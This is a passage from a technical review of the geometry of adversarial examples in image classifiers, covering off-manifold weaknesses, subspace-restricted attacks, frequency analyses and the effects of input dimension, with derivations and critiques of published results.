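The residual has zero product with every input in V, so neither the training loss nor the test accuracy depends on it. It can change the output only when a perturbation moves the input out of V.

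The same holds for the first layer of a deeper fully connected network, where the gradient for each unit is still a multiple of the input. The argument also holds with momentum, which only adds up earlier steps. The optimiser Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so it can push weights out of V unless the unused directions are whole coordinates, such as pixels that are zero in every image. Weight decay changes the residual because it shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

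### Data on a line

Suppose the inputs are points in a plane and the training data lie on the horizontal axis, with (3, 0) in the positive class and (−3, 0) in the negative one. The classifier computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and starts from w = (0.1, 0.8). For both points, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is a multiple of (3, 0), so training raises w₁ and leaves w₂ at 0.8. If training stops at w₁ = 0.4, the two points score 1.2 and −1.2, and the classifier labels both correctly.

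The point (3, 0) has to move a distance of 3 along the line before its label changes. If it moves perpendicular to the line instead, to (3, −t), its score is 1.2 − 0.8t, which reaches zero at t = 1.5. This perturbation is half as long, and the perturbed point is about four times as far from the negative example as from the positive one.

With more unused directions, a much shorter perturbation can change the label. If there are 100 unused coordinates, each with a starting weight of 0.8 or −0.8, the off-line part of w has length 0.8 × √100 = 8. A step of just over 1.2/8 = 0.15 along it changes the label, and each unused coordinate changes by only about 0.015. If the starting weights were a tenth as large, the step would have to be just over 1.5.

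Tanay and Griffin described this geometry in 2016 as boundary tilting. In the example above, the boundary 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0 is tilted by 63° from the vertical line midway between the two training points, and its distance from (3, 0) is 3·cos 63°, or about 1.3. As the tilt approaches 90°, this distance approaches zero, although both points keep their correct labels. Tanay and Griffin analysed linear classifiers and associated strong tilts with overfitting, which regularisation can reduce. The tilt in our example comes from the starting weights and occurs without overfitting. In Shamir and colleagues' dimpled manifold model, the boundary runs along the data, which is an extreme tilt with dents in it.

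### Theorems for two-layer networks

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved versions of this for the network N(x) above, with d inputs and h hidden units. They assume the following.

- The training inputs lie exactly in a linear subspace V, with ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it. Their number and arrangement within V don't matter.
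- The first-layer weights start as independent normal numbers with variance 1/d, a standard choice.
- Each uᵢ is 1/√h or −1/√h and stays fixed.
- Gradient descent, full or stochastic, trains the first layer on the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yN(x))), without weight decay.

Their result on gradients concerns any input x in V at which a of the hidden units are active (have a non-negative input). The part of the gradient of N perpendicular to V has a length of at least

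√( aℓ / (2hd) ),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights. This part is the sum of a random vectors, uᵢ(I − P)wᵢ, whose coordinates each have variance 1/(hd), so its squared length averages aℓ/(hd). The average still applies after training because the random parts have had no influence on which units are active at x.

For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with ℓ = 3,000 and half the units active, the bound is 0.49. If the network were linear around x, an input with a score of 1 would need a perturbation of length at most about 2, while an input with coordinates of about 1 has a length of about 55.

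But hidden units switch on and off as the input moves, so a large gradient doesn't guarantee a short perturbation. For that, Melamed and colleagues need many more unused directions than hidden units, ℓ ≥ 32(h − 1)·ln(h²d). Then, with probability at least 1 − 5(he^(−ℓ/16) + d^(−1/2)), a perturbation perpendicular to V changes the sign of N(x), and its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (h/a′) · √(d/ℓ),

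where a′ is the number of active units that push the score towards the other class. The perturbation is a weighted sum of the residuals (I − P)wᵢ of all hidden units. It runs along the same line for every input in V, and only its sign and length depend on x.

The theorem matters mainly for very large d. With ℓ = 3,000 at CIFAR-10 size, the condition allows at most 8 hidden units, and at ImageNet size it allows about 200. If a′ is a quarter of h, the length bound at CIFAR-10 size is 46 for a score of 1, which is not much less than the input's length. As d grows, the bound stays proportional to the score, while the input's length grows as √d. Melamed and colleagues argue that training effectively stops when the lowest score on the training set reaches the order of (ln d)², which is far below √d for large enough d. They attribute the limit on hidden units to their proof technique.

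Their small experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the cases covered by the proof. They trained networks with 100 hidden units per layer on seven points along a diagonal line in the plane. Even when they trained every layer from default starting weights, the boundary still passed close to these points in directions off the line, in both two-layer and five-layer networks.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

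If leftover weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that when the starting weights have standard deviation β, the perpendicular part of the gradient is, with high probability, at most β√(2aℓ/h). Reducing β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) lowers this bound to 1/√d, so canceling a score of 1 in a linear network would take a perturbation about as long as the input.

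Weight decay has a similar effect. With step size η and decay λ, each step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηλ, and the gradient from the data adds nothing to it. After T steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)^T remains.

They tested the effect of the starting weights with a three-layer network on two datasets that lie in exact subspaces: points on a sphere of 28 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST digits projected onto their first 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's starting weights by increasingly large factors. As the starting weights shrank, PGD perturbations became longer, both when the attack was unrestricted and when it was confined to the directions perpendicular to the data. Perturbations confined to the data subspace hardly changed. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the experiment changed only the starting weights, but real digits don't lie in a 32-dimensional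 subspace.

### Training to convergence

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that leftover weights matter only because training stops. In the example on the line, if training continued, w₁ would keep growing while w₂ stayed at 0.8, so the boundary would slowly approach vertical. They rely on a theorem by Lyu and Li about two-layer ReLU networks trained until the loss approaches zero. In the limit, each hidden unit's weight vector is, up to scale, a weighted sum of training inputs. This sum lies in V, so the weakness that Melamed and colleagues describe disappears. Getting close to the limit may take a very large number of training steps, because under the logistic loss the scores grow only with the logarithm of that number.

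Haldar and colleagues prove that a different weakness remains after training converges. Their data form k clusters, each with one label. Within a cluster, points vary in m dimensions around a mean of length √m, and the means of different clusters are nearly perpendicular. A distance-preserving map places the clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster is then shifted randomly, with variance τ² per coordinate, and each point receives noise of length at most 1.

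The shifts point mostly off the manifold, and all points of a cluster share the same one, so a network can use them to recognise the cluster. The trained weights therefore contain the shifts, and the attacker's perturbation is a combination of them. With a dimension gap g = d − m, and c as the share of clusters in the smaller class, the converged network classifies new points correctly with high probability, but an off-manifold perturbation with the following size changes the label:

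- ℓ2 length of order m / (c√(kgτ²));
- largest coordinate of order m√(2 ln 2g) / (cgτ).

Under the assumptions, τ² shrinks in proportion to 1/d, so as the gap grows, the bound on the ℓ2 length levels off and the bound on the largest coordinate falls to zero. The bound on the largest coordinate falls mostly because a fixed ℓ2 length spread over more coordinates needs a smaller change in each.

Real images are also far from meeting this theorem's conditions. One condition requires gτ², the typical squared length of the off-manifold shift, to exceed about 2,900 even with only two clusters. Another requires the squared shifts to be well below the intrinsic dimension m, so m would have to be in the thousands. Estimates of m for photographs are mostly between 13 and 43.

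The two theories describe different weaknesses. In Melamed and colleagues' theory, the off-data directions contain no signal, so the network's response to them comes from its starting weights. Haldar and colleagues instead propose that the network has learned a faint signal about the class from these directions, much like the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. This explains why their experimental results differ on the remedy. In simulations with cluster shifts and 100 intrinsic dimensions, Haldar and colleagues found that smaller starting weights or weight decay made networks only slightly more robust.

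They also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases d without adding information. As the border widened, the ℓ2 perturbations that fooled a convolutional network became shorter, until their length levelled off. The curve has the shape the theorem predicts, but the cause must be different, because a border identical in every image contains no shift that could identify a cluster.

### Pixels that never change

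Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of this kind in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*. They spread the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image over a bigger grid and filled the gaps with a constant. With a spacing of 5, each block of 25 pixels contains one original pixel and 24 inserted ones. Because the inserted pixels are constant across the data, changing one moves the image off the data. A ResNet-18 trained on the expanded images classified 95.63% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.47% for one trained on ordinary images. Its accuracy fell to 0% under each of five attacks that could change every pixel, original or inserted, by up to 8/255.

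Bai and colleagues then reset the inserted pixels of the adversarial images to their constant value. This is an orthogonal projection onto the flat set that contains all expanded images. Accuracy rose to between 60.02% and 88.11%, depending on the attack. They give the average as about 85%, although their five figures average 81.9%. They conclude that the vulnerability comes almost entirely from the inserted pixels.

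The attacks did not account for the reset. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and present the reset as a way to study geometry, not as an unbeatable defence. An attacker who knew about the reset would change only the original pixels, which would probably eliminate the recovered accuracy. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which have no other pixels, PGD with the same limit reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 0.07%.

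The conclusion also lacks a baseline. Inserted pixels make up 96% of the image, so a perturbation that changes every pixel equally has 96% of its squared length in those pixels. Removing that much of a perturbation could restore many labels, whatever caused the vulnerability. A suitable control would remove the perturbation from a random 96% of the pixels.

Results for other spacings give more evidence about the mechanism. The network's first layer slides a 7 × 7 filter across the image, and the stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The table shows average accuracy after the reset.

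| Spacing | Stride 2 | Stride 3 | Stride 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 54.67% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 76.14% | 0.02% | 77.16% |
| 4 | 26.87% | 73.48% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 81.87% | 83.19% | 87.12% |

The reset fails completely in the four cases where the stride is a multiple of the spacing. Bai and colleagues suggest that, with aligned grids, the network learns less clearly that the inserted pixels are constant. The derivation above offers a simpler explanation. In these cases, each filter weight either always falls on inserted pixels or never does. If the inserted value is zero, the weights that always fall on inserted pixels get no gradient from the data, and weight decay shrinks them. By a rough calculation, they would end training at less than a ten-thousandth of their starting values. The network then hardly responds to the inserted pixels, so the attack has to work through the original ones,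 and resetting the inserted pixels changes nothing.

With other spacings, the same filter weights cover original pixels at some positions and inserted ones at others. Training adjusts these weights to the original pixels, but they respond just as strongly when an attacker changes an inserted pixel. The sensitivity to off-data directions therefore comes mainly from trained weights rather than from what remains of the initial ones. The grey borders on MNIST may have worked the same way.

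### Codimension and the density of the data

Extra dimensions don't make every classifier vulnerable. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. If all the data lie in V and z is perpendicular to V, then for every training example xᵢ

‖x + z − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − xᵢ‖² + ‖z‖².

The perturbation z adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the nearest example stays the same however long z is. Higher codimension gives an attacker more directions, but whether they help depends on how the classifier labels points away from the data.

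*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* generalises this to classes on separate curved manifolds. Let r be the distance from the data to the ideal boundary, midway between the classes, and suppose a classifier should be correct everywhere within ε of the data, where ε is less than r. A nearest-neighbour classifier achieves this if every point on the manifolds has a training example within 2(r − ε). An idealised form of adversarial training, which guarantees correct labels only within r of each training example, needs an example within r − ε of every point. For two flat, parallel classes of dimension m, this idealised learner needs at least 2^(m/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier, a factor of about 5,800 when m = 25.

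A related theorem compares volumes. The balls of radius ε around the training examples can cover the whole manifold and still fill very little of the region within ε of it. For n examples on a manifold of dimension m and volume vol(M), the share they fill is at most of the order

(2π/(d − m))^(m/2) · n·ε^m / vol(M).

The paper's experiments use two square sheets, 20 units on each side and 2 units apart, with 225 training examples on each. For one sheet and ε = 1, the exact version of the bound implies that the balls around the training examples cover at most 29% of the region within ε of the sheet in codimension 10, 3.5% in codimension 100 and 0.7% in codimension 500. The theorem doesn't show that the uncovered region contains errors, because the idealised learner may assign any label there, whereas a real network extrapolates in some regular way.

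The experiments show that networks do make errors in directions outside the data. On two concentric circles with 1,000 training points each, ordinary networks became steadily less robust as the researchers added coordinates that were zero for every point. The derivation for untrained weights applies directly to these coordinates. A nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labelled almost all of the resulting adversarial examples.

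Networks adversarially trained on the sheets with a budget of 1 could still be fooled by perturbations smaller than 1, and the perturbations needed to fool them shrank as the codimension grew. Perturbed examples leave V, so they train the weights outside it. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training should remove off-manifold weaknesses because the perturbed examples fill all d dimensions, but they acknowledge that filling a high-dimensional space takes many examples. Even with 6,498 examples, the adversarially trained network was less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450.

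### Errors on the manifold itself

None of this explains adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied these in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), using data with a codimension of only 1. The two classes were spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in a 500-dimensional space. A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points.

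They then ran PGD, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its sphere. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that some such errors are unavoidable for any model that isn't perfect. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

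Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With n = 500, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator, wherever one puts the poles. A cap around one pole must therefore reach almost to the equator to contain even 1% of the surface, and most points are then close to it.

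The bound is much weaker in low dimensions. For n = 25 and an error rate of 5%, it is about a third of the sphere's radius, a large perturbation. If photographs have an intrinsic dimension of a few dozen, the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier that has an error rate of a few per cent and resists small on-manifold perturbations.

More data also helps on the manifold in a way it can't off the manifold, because no number of examples in V would train the weights outside V. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With a million examples, the boundary was wrong along more than half of the 500 axes, even though random testing found no errors. With unlimited examples, the network learned a perfect boundary. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* likewise describes the spheres as under-sampled, and finds off-manifold adversarial examples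 even where dense sampling leaves no errors on the manifold.

### Photographs and convolutional networks

Real photographs don't lie in a proper subspace. Melamed and colleagues point out that 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, but the other 2,856 still hold 5%. A curved manifold can also span far more dimensions than it has. A circle has one dimension but spans a plane, and a curved manifold of 25 dimensions could span all 3,072. Training could then change the weights in every direction, although each image would still have thousands of directions perpendicular to its tangent space. Melamed and colleagues leave open whether short perturbations must exist in those directions.

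A little variance doesn't change the picture abruptly. For a linear model trained on squared error, the share of the starting weight that remains along component i after T steps is

(1 − ηλᵢ)^T ≈ e^(−ηλᵢT),

where λᵢ is the variance of the data along the component. With η = 0.01 and T = 40,000, about 96% of the starting weight survives for a variance of 0.0001, but only 2% for a variance of 0.01. A fully connected network trained without weight decay may therefore stay close to its random start along many of the last components.

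Convolutional networks, which most studies of photographs use, are different because training can reach every direction of a first-layer filter. Each filter covers a small patch, so its gradient is a combination of image patches. A 3 × 3 colour patch has only 27 values, and patches from real photographs vary at least slightly in all 27 directions, even when the full images have thousands of directions in which they hardly vary. Units in deeper layers could still have untrained directions if their inputs span only part of the available space, but the theorems don't cover those units.

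Measurements on trained networks are also evidence against leftover starting weights being the main cause. Random starting weights would spread their effect evenly over the components that training never reached. But the shortest perturbations that Mouton measured on CIFAR-10 were strongest, per component, on the middle components, where the data vary enough to train the network.

Among real cases, the theorem on gradients applies most clearly to a fully connected network trained on MNIST without weight decay. The border pixels supply about 74 directions in which the digits don't vary. If half the hidden units are active, the gradient along those directions has a length of at least 0.15 with 99% probability. An attacker could exploit this, but the perturbation would depend on that network's random starting weights and would contain no information about what digits look like. A second network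 with different starting weights would have a nearly perpendicular weak direction, so the perturbation should not transfer. Weights left over from initialization can therefore explain some of the network-specific blind spots that Crawford and colleagues call bugs, but not the perturbations that Ilyas and colleagues used to train an accurate new classifier.

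## How an attack's success depends on the dimension of the subspace it may use

An attack confined to a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as an unrestricted attack does. So when Shamir and colleagues confined attacks to the data manifold, the fair comparison was with attacks confined to a random subspace of the same dimension. In practice, an attacker may control only one of several sensors, or may search a small subspace because trying every direction would take too many queries.

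### A flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an image x is flat. Let D be its distance from x, and let n be the unit vector perpendicular to it (its unit normal). A perturbation δ reaches the boundary when

n·δ = D.

Without restrictions, the shortest solution is δ = D·n, with length D. If δ has to lie in a subspace with projection matrix P, then n·δ = (Pn)·δ, so only the part of the normal inside the subspace helps. The best perturbation points along Pn, and its length is

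D / ‖Pn‖.

Projecting the normal onto a random m-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, a fraction m/d of its squared length, so ‖Pn‖ is about √(m/d) and the distance to the boundary within the subspace grows to about D·√(d/m).

For a CIFAR-10 image and m = 50, the factor is √(3,072/50), or about 7.8, and about two thirds of random subspaces give a factor between 7.2 and 8.8. The shortest adversarial perturbations for Li and colleagues' DenseNet averaged 0.090 in length, so an attack within 50 random dimensions would need a length of about 0.7. This typically changes each pixel value by 0.013, or about 3 of the 255 brightness steps, which is still hard to see. Removing 98% of the attacker's dimensions would therefore not make this network safe.

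With m = 1, the attacker can only move along one random line, and the factor is about 55. This explains why classifiers that fail under tiny adversarial perturbations can tolerate much larger random noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same √d scaling for linear classifiers with random weights and finds that the predictions are also accurate for deep image networks.

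### When the boundary curves

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved bounds on how closely the distance follows √(d/m). For a flat boundary between two classes and m = 250, the distance is between about 0.90 and 1.13 times the predicted value with at least 90% probability. These bounds depend on m but not on d. They are much wider for m = 1, because a single random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

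Curvature matters more for a restricted attack than for an unrestricted one because the restricted attack travels farther, and mostly sideways. It covers a distance of about t = D·√(d/m). If the boundary curves like a sphere of radius R, by then it has moved away from its flat approximation by about

t²/(2R) = (d/m)·D²/(2R).

This is small compared with D only if R is much larger than (d/m)·D/2. Fawzi and colleagues' condition has the same form. They define R as the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, taken at the point where the boundary bends most. They require

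R ≥ 5ζ·(d/m)·D,

where ζ is a constant that approaches 1 as m grows. The restricted distance is then, with high probability, between about 0.875 and 1.45 times D·√(d/m), apart from similar constants. With two classes, images of CIFAR-10 size and m = 50, R has to be about 645 times the distance to the boundary for the result to hold with a probability of at least 90% (ζ is then about 2.1).

The condition applies separately to each pair of classes, so the sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it. But it assumes that each pair's boundary is smooth. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and no ball can touch a crease from the inside, so strictly speaking, such a network fails the condition.

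Trained networks nevertheless fit the prediction closely. Fawzi and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per network, drawing a new random subspace for each image. They divided the measured increase in distance by √(d/m), so a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
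| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

For the two ImageNet networks at m = d/100, the standard deviations around these averages were 0.06 and 0.08. If the boundary were flat, the random choice of subspace alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.02. The extra variation could come from the boundary's curvature or from searches that missed the nearest boundary point.

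Fawzi and colleagues drew slices through the shortest perturbation and a random direction instead of computing the curvature, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The boundary looked almost straight in these planes, except where the boundaries of two classes met. This suggests the curvature is low, but the boundary could still bend sharply in planes they did not draw.

Another experiment used a non-random subspace, spanned by shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". This subspace had about one dimension for every 228 in the image. Adding a faint combination of these copies, invisible in the final picture, made the network label the image a pineapple.

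### Success rates within a fixed budget

Most evaluations fix a budget and report how often an attack succeeds, although distances to the boundary are convenient for theory. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured this success rate for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They ran PGD within random subspaces, varying the dimension and the budget, and drew a new subspace for every image. Some subspaces were spanned by randomly chosen pixel coordinates and others by random perpendicular vectors. The ImageNet tests used 10,000 images.

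Success fell as the subspace shrank, but it fell substantially only below about 10% of the input dimensions. The curves of success against budget had almost the same shape for every dimension and differed only in horizontal scale. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

the curves nearly coincided. Here V is the subspace, X is the whole input space, and p is the norm that limits the perturbation. For the ℓ2 norm, q = 2 and the factor is √(m/d), in agreement with Fawzi and colleagues. For the ℓ∞ norm, q = 1 and the factor is m/d. An attacker limited to a tenth of the coordinates therefore needs about 3.2 times the ℓ2 budget, or ten times the ℓ∞ budget, to succeed as often as before.

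A linear classifier with score w·x + b shows where the exponent comes from. If an attacker may change m coordinates and the perturbation has an ℓp norm of at most ε, the score can change by at most

ε · (Σ |wᵢ|^q)^(1/q),

with the sum taken over those m coordinates. For ℓ∞, the attacker changes each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the changes add up to ε·Σ|wᵢ|. A random choice of m coordinates contains about m/d of the full sum, and raising this fraction to the power 1/q gives the formula. For norms other than ℓ2, the derivation works only for subspaces made of pixel coordinates, because rotating a perturbation changes its norm.

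Godfrey and colleagues treat p = 1 separately. In that case q is infinite, so the exponent 1/q is zero and the formula would predict that the subspace's dimension doesn't matter. In the linear model, an attacker whose change is limited in ℓ1 norm does best by changing only the coordinate with the largest weight. A random subset of coordinates usually has a smaller largest weight than the full set, but how much smaller depends on how the weights are distributed, so no fixed power of m/d fits. With normally distributed weights, for example, 1% of the coordinates of an ImageNet image would have a largest weight only about a quarter below the overall maximum. Real pixels also have a limited range, so the attacker may have to spread the change over several pixels.

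### What the scaling law supports

The fit supports the view that networks behave almost linearly near an image. The linear model predicts a different exponent for each norm, with nothing to adjust, and the two exponents tested were right. Some other geometries would give different results. If an image lay at the centre of a spherical region, for instance, the boundary would be equally far away in subspaces of every dimension. A bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues published in 2019, based on how volume is distributed in high dimensions, would also suggest no dependence on m for the two norms tested. Godfrey and colleagues do not call the bound inconsistent with their data, because its proof uses a chain of inequalities that other approximations might change.

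But the evidence for linearity comes from gradient-based attacks. PGD and the search used by Fawzi and colleagues both follow a local linear approximation, so they could miss a closer part of the boundary that only a curved path would reach. The law could also hold for a moderately curved boundary if the effects of curvature average out over random subspaces.

The scaling law also doesn't explain why the boundary is close. It predicts how much farther a restricted attack must go, given the unrestricted distance D. Two networks can follow it equally well even if D is small in one because of untrained weights and in the other because of faint but real patterns in the data.

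### Low-frequency subspaces

The formula √(d/m) describes random subspaces, which contain mostly fine-grained noise. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, chose smooth patterns instead. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes each colour channel of an image as a sum of waves, and kept only the longest waves. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet images within these low-frequency subspaces. The distances below are calculated from their mean squared errors, relative to the unrestricted attack.

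| Waves kept per colour | Dimensions | Success rate | Distance | √(d/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 (all) | 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 14 × 14 | 588 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| 7 × 7 | 147 | 56.0% | 2.4 | 32 |

With 1.6% of the dimensions, the attack still always succeeded, at 1.6 times the usual distance instead of the eight times expected for a random subspace. (The last two distances may be too low if the averages leave out images on which the attack failed.) For a nearly linear classifier, a factor of 1.6 means that these 2,352 dimensions contain about 40% of the gradient's squared length. Li and colleagues similarly found that the top 6,351 principal components held 33% to 63% of the gradient in ordinary ImageNet networks.

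Random noise was also more effective in the low-frequency subspace. Guo and colleagues added noise of equal length to 1,000 ImageNet images. The noise changed a ResNet-50's labels most often when it was limited to about 28 × 28 waves per colour, and least often when it could include all frequencies. This helps black-box attacks, which rely only on the classifier's outputs and find useful directions by trial and error. Restricting them to low frequencies cut their queries to between a quarter and a half of the original number. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) analyses such attacks theoretically and gives conditions that guarantee adversarial perturbations exist in a subspace much smaller than the image space.

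A smaller search space might make an attack more efficient regardless of which perturbations the space contains. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* by restricting attacks to different frequency ranges. Against the leading defences from a 2017 competition, the restriction helped only if it kept the low frequencies. Defences based on adversarial training were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks. However, these perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of 16/255 per pixel, so the result may not apply to imperceptible changes.

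### Frequencies and low-variance directions

Most of the variation in photographs is in the low frequencies, so images vary little along high-frequency directions. Guo and colleagues' results therefore count against the claim that attacks have to use low-variance directions, but they don't settle where unrestricted perturbations lie.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image and averaged the strength of the successful perturbations at each frequency. For a network with ordinary training, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies, as random noise is, so the high frequencies held no more of them than chance predicts. People describe these perturbations as high-frequency noise because they contain far more high-frequency detail than photographs do. For an adversarially trained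 network, the perturbations were concentrated in the low frequencies, as photographs are.

Yin and colleagues also tested one frequency at a time, adding a single wave with an ℓ2 length of 4 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recording the error rate for each wave. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with random noise both greatly improved robustness at high frequencies and slightly reduced it at the very lowest. The researchers infer that filtering out high frequencies can't make a classifier robust, since an attacker could easily find errors among the frequencies that remain.

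High frequencies can help a network classify images. Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet images and trained networks on what remained. The networks reached over 50% accuracy, even though the remaining patterns are nearly invisible to people. Low-variance directions such as these can therefore contain a good deal of class information, as Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features requires.

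The even spread seems to conflict with Mouton's measurements on CIFAR-10, where the shortest perturbations were strongest on the middle principal components, but the two studies used different attacks and networks. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) applies the Fourier transform to a network's input gradient. It finds that the frequencies a network responds to most depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, so there may be no single pattern across networks.

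The meaning of "low frequency" also depends on image size. Guo and colleagues' subspace with 28 × 28 waves per colour contains nearly as much detail as a whole 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. The 40% of the gradient in that subspace may therefore lie in patterns that would count as medium or high frequencies in CIFAR-10. If so, the 40% figure would be consistent with Li and colleagues' result that the gradients of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks lay less in the leading 300 components than a random vector would.

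### Changing the size of the input

Reducing m restricts the attacker but leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas reducing d means training a new classifier on smaller inputs, which may have a different D. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that attacking within m dimensions is effectively equivalent to attacking a model with m inputs. In the linear model, this holds only if the new classifier's weights on the remaining inputs are the same size as the original's. But a network trained on fewer pixels may well rely more on each of them.

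In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied the input size directly. They took three sets of large photographs or generated images and shrank each image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the number of inputs ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. The three tasks were to identify the kind of vegetable seed (out of 15), the kind of food (out of 30), and the AI generator that had made the image (out of ten). For each task and image size, they trained four architectures in four versions each, for a total of 192 networks. One version used ordinary training, one used adversarial training, and two cleaned up the image before classifying it.

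The attack followed the gradient until the label changed. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error (MSE) per pixel value at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly. The table gives this value for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes, with the corresponding ℓ2 length, √(d·MSE).

| Dataset | MSE, 64 pixels | MSE, 400 pixels | Length, 64 pixels | Length, 400 pixels |
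|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated images | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The MSE fell by a factor of 6 to 23, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the input dimension grows. But the total length of the perturbations increased on all three datasets, because the input dimension grew 39-fold, more than the MSE fell. MSE is the better guide to visibility, since enlarging an image and a pattern on it leaves the pattern's MSE about the same but increases its length. However, the boundary moved farther from the images in input space, both for these networks and for most of the others. The exceptions were seven of the sixteen combinations of architecture and version on the generated images, all ResNet50s or MobileNets. Their MSE fell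 by factors of about 50 to 340, so their boundaries moved closer by either measure.

Part of the drop in MSE for seeds comes from comparing different networks, because the most robust one was an EfficientNet at 64 pixels and a ResNet50 at the larger sizes. For the adversarially trained ResNet50 alone, the MSE fell by a factor of 5.6 instead of 15.

Shrinking a photograph also removes fine detail, so the networks for larger images had both more inputs and more information to learn from. This could matter most for identifying generators, which may leave only fine traces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension has a stronger effect when a task depends on weak cues.

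Input dimension and subspace dimension are easy to confuse in one of the architectures, which resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before extracting features with CLIP. The network therefore always has 150,528 inputs, but an attacker who starts from a 64 × 64 image can reach only a 12,288-dimensional subspace of smooth patterns. With undefended CLIP on the food images, the MSE still fell by a factor of 6.5 between the smallest and largest image sizes. Since the number of network inputs stayed the same, it can't explain this drop, but the larger set of perturbations available to the attacker might.

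### Choosing the wrong label

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label usually needs a larger perturbation than one who will accept any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared the two for the most robust networks by dividing the MSE of targeted attacks, averaged over target classes, by that of untargeted ones. From the smallest images to the largest, the ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 for seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 for food. For generated images, it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 pixels and then rose to 3.9 at 400. They attribute the rise to numerical fluctuations, since the perturbations at that size are extremely small. Because MSE is based on squared differences, a ratio of 3.8 corresponds to a perturbation only about twice as long. For the hardest target class, the MSE ratio was between 3 and 6.5.

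They also prove that the relative extra cost approaches zero as the dimension grows, provided every class fills at least a fixed share of the input space. The proof extends the bound by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, which treats images as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Nearly all points in such a cube lie close to any region that fills a fixed share of it. The result applies to images only if each class is spread widely enough through the cube.

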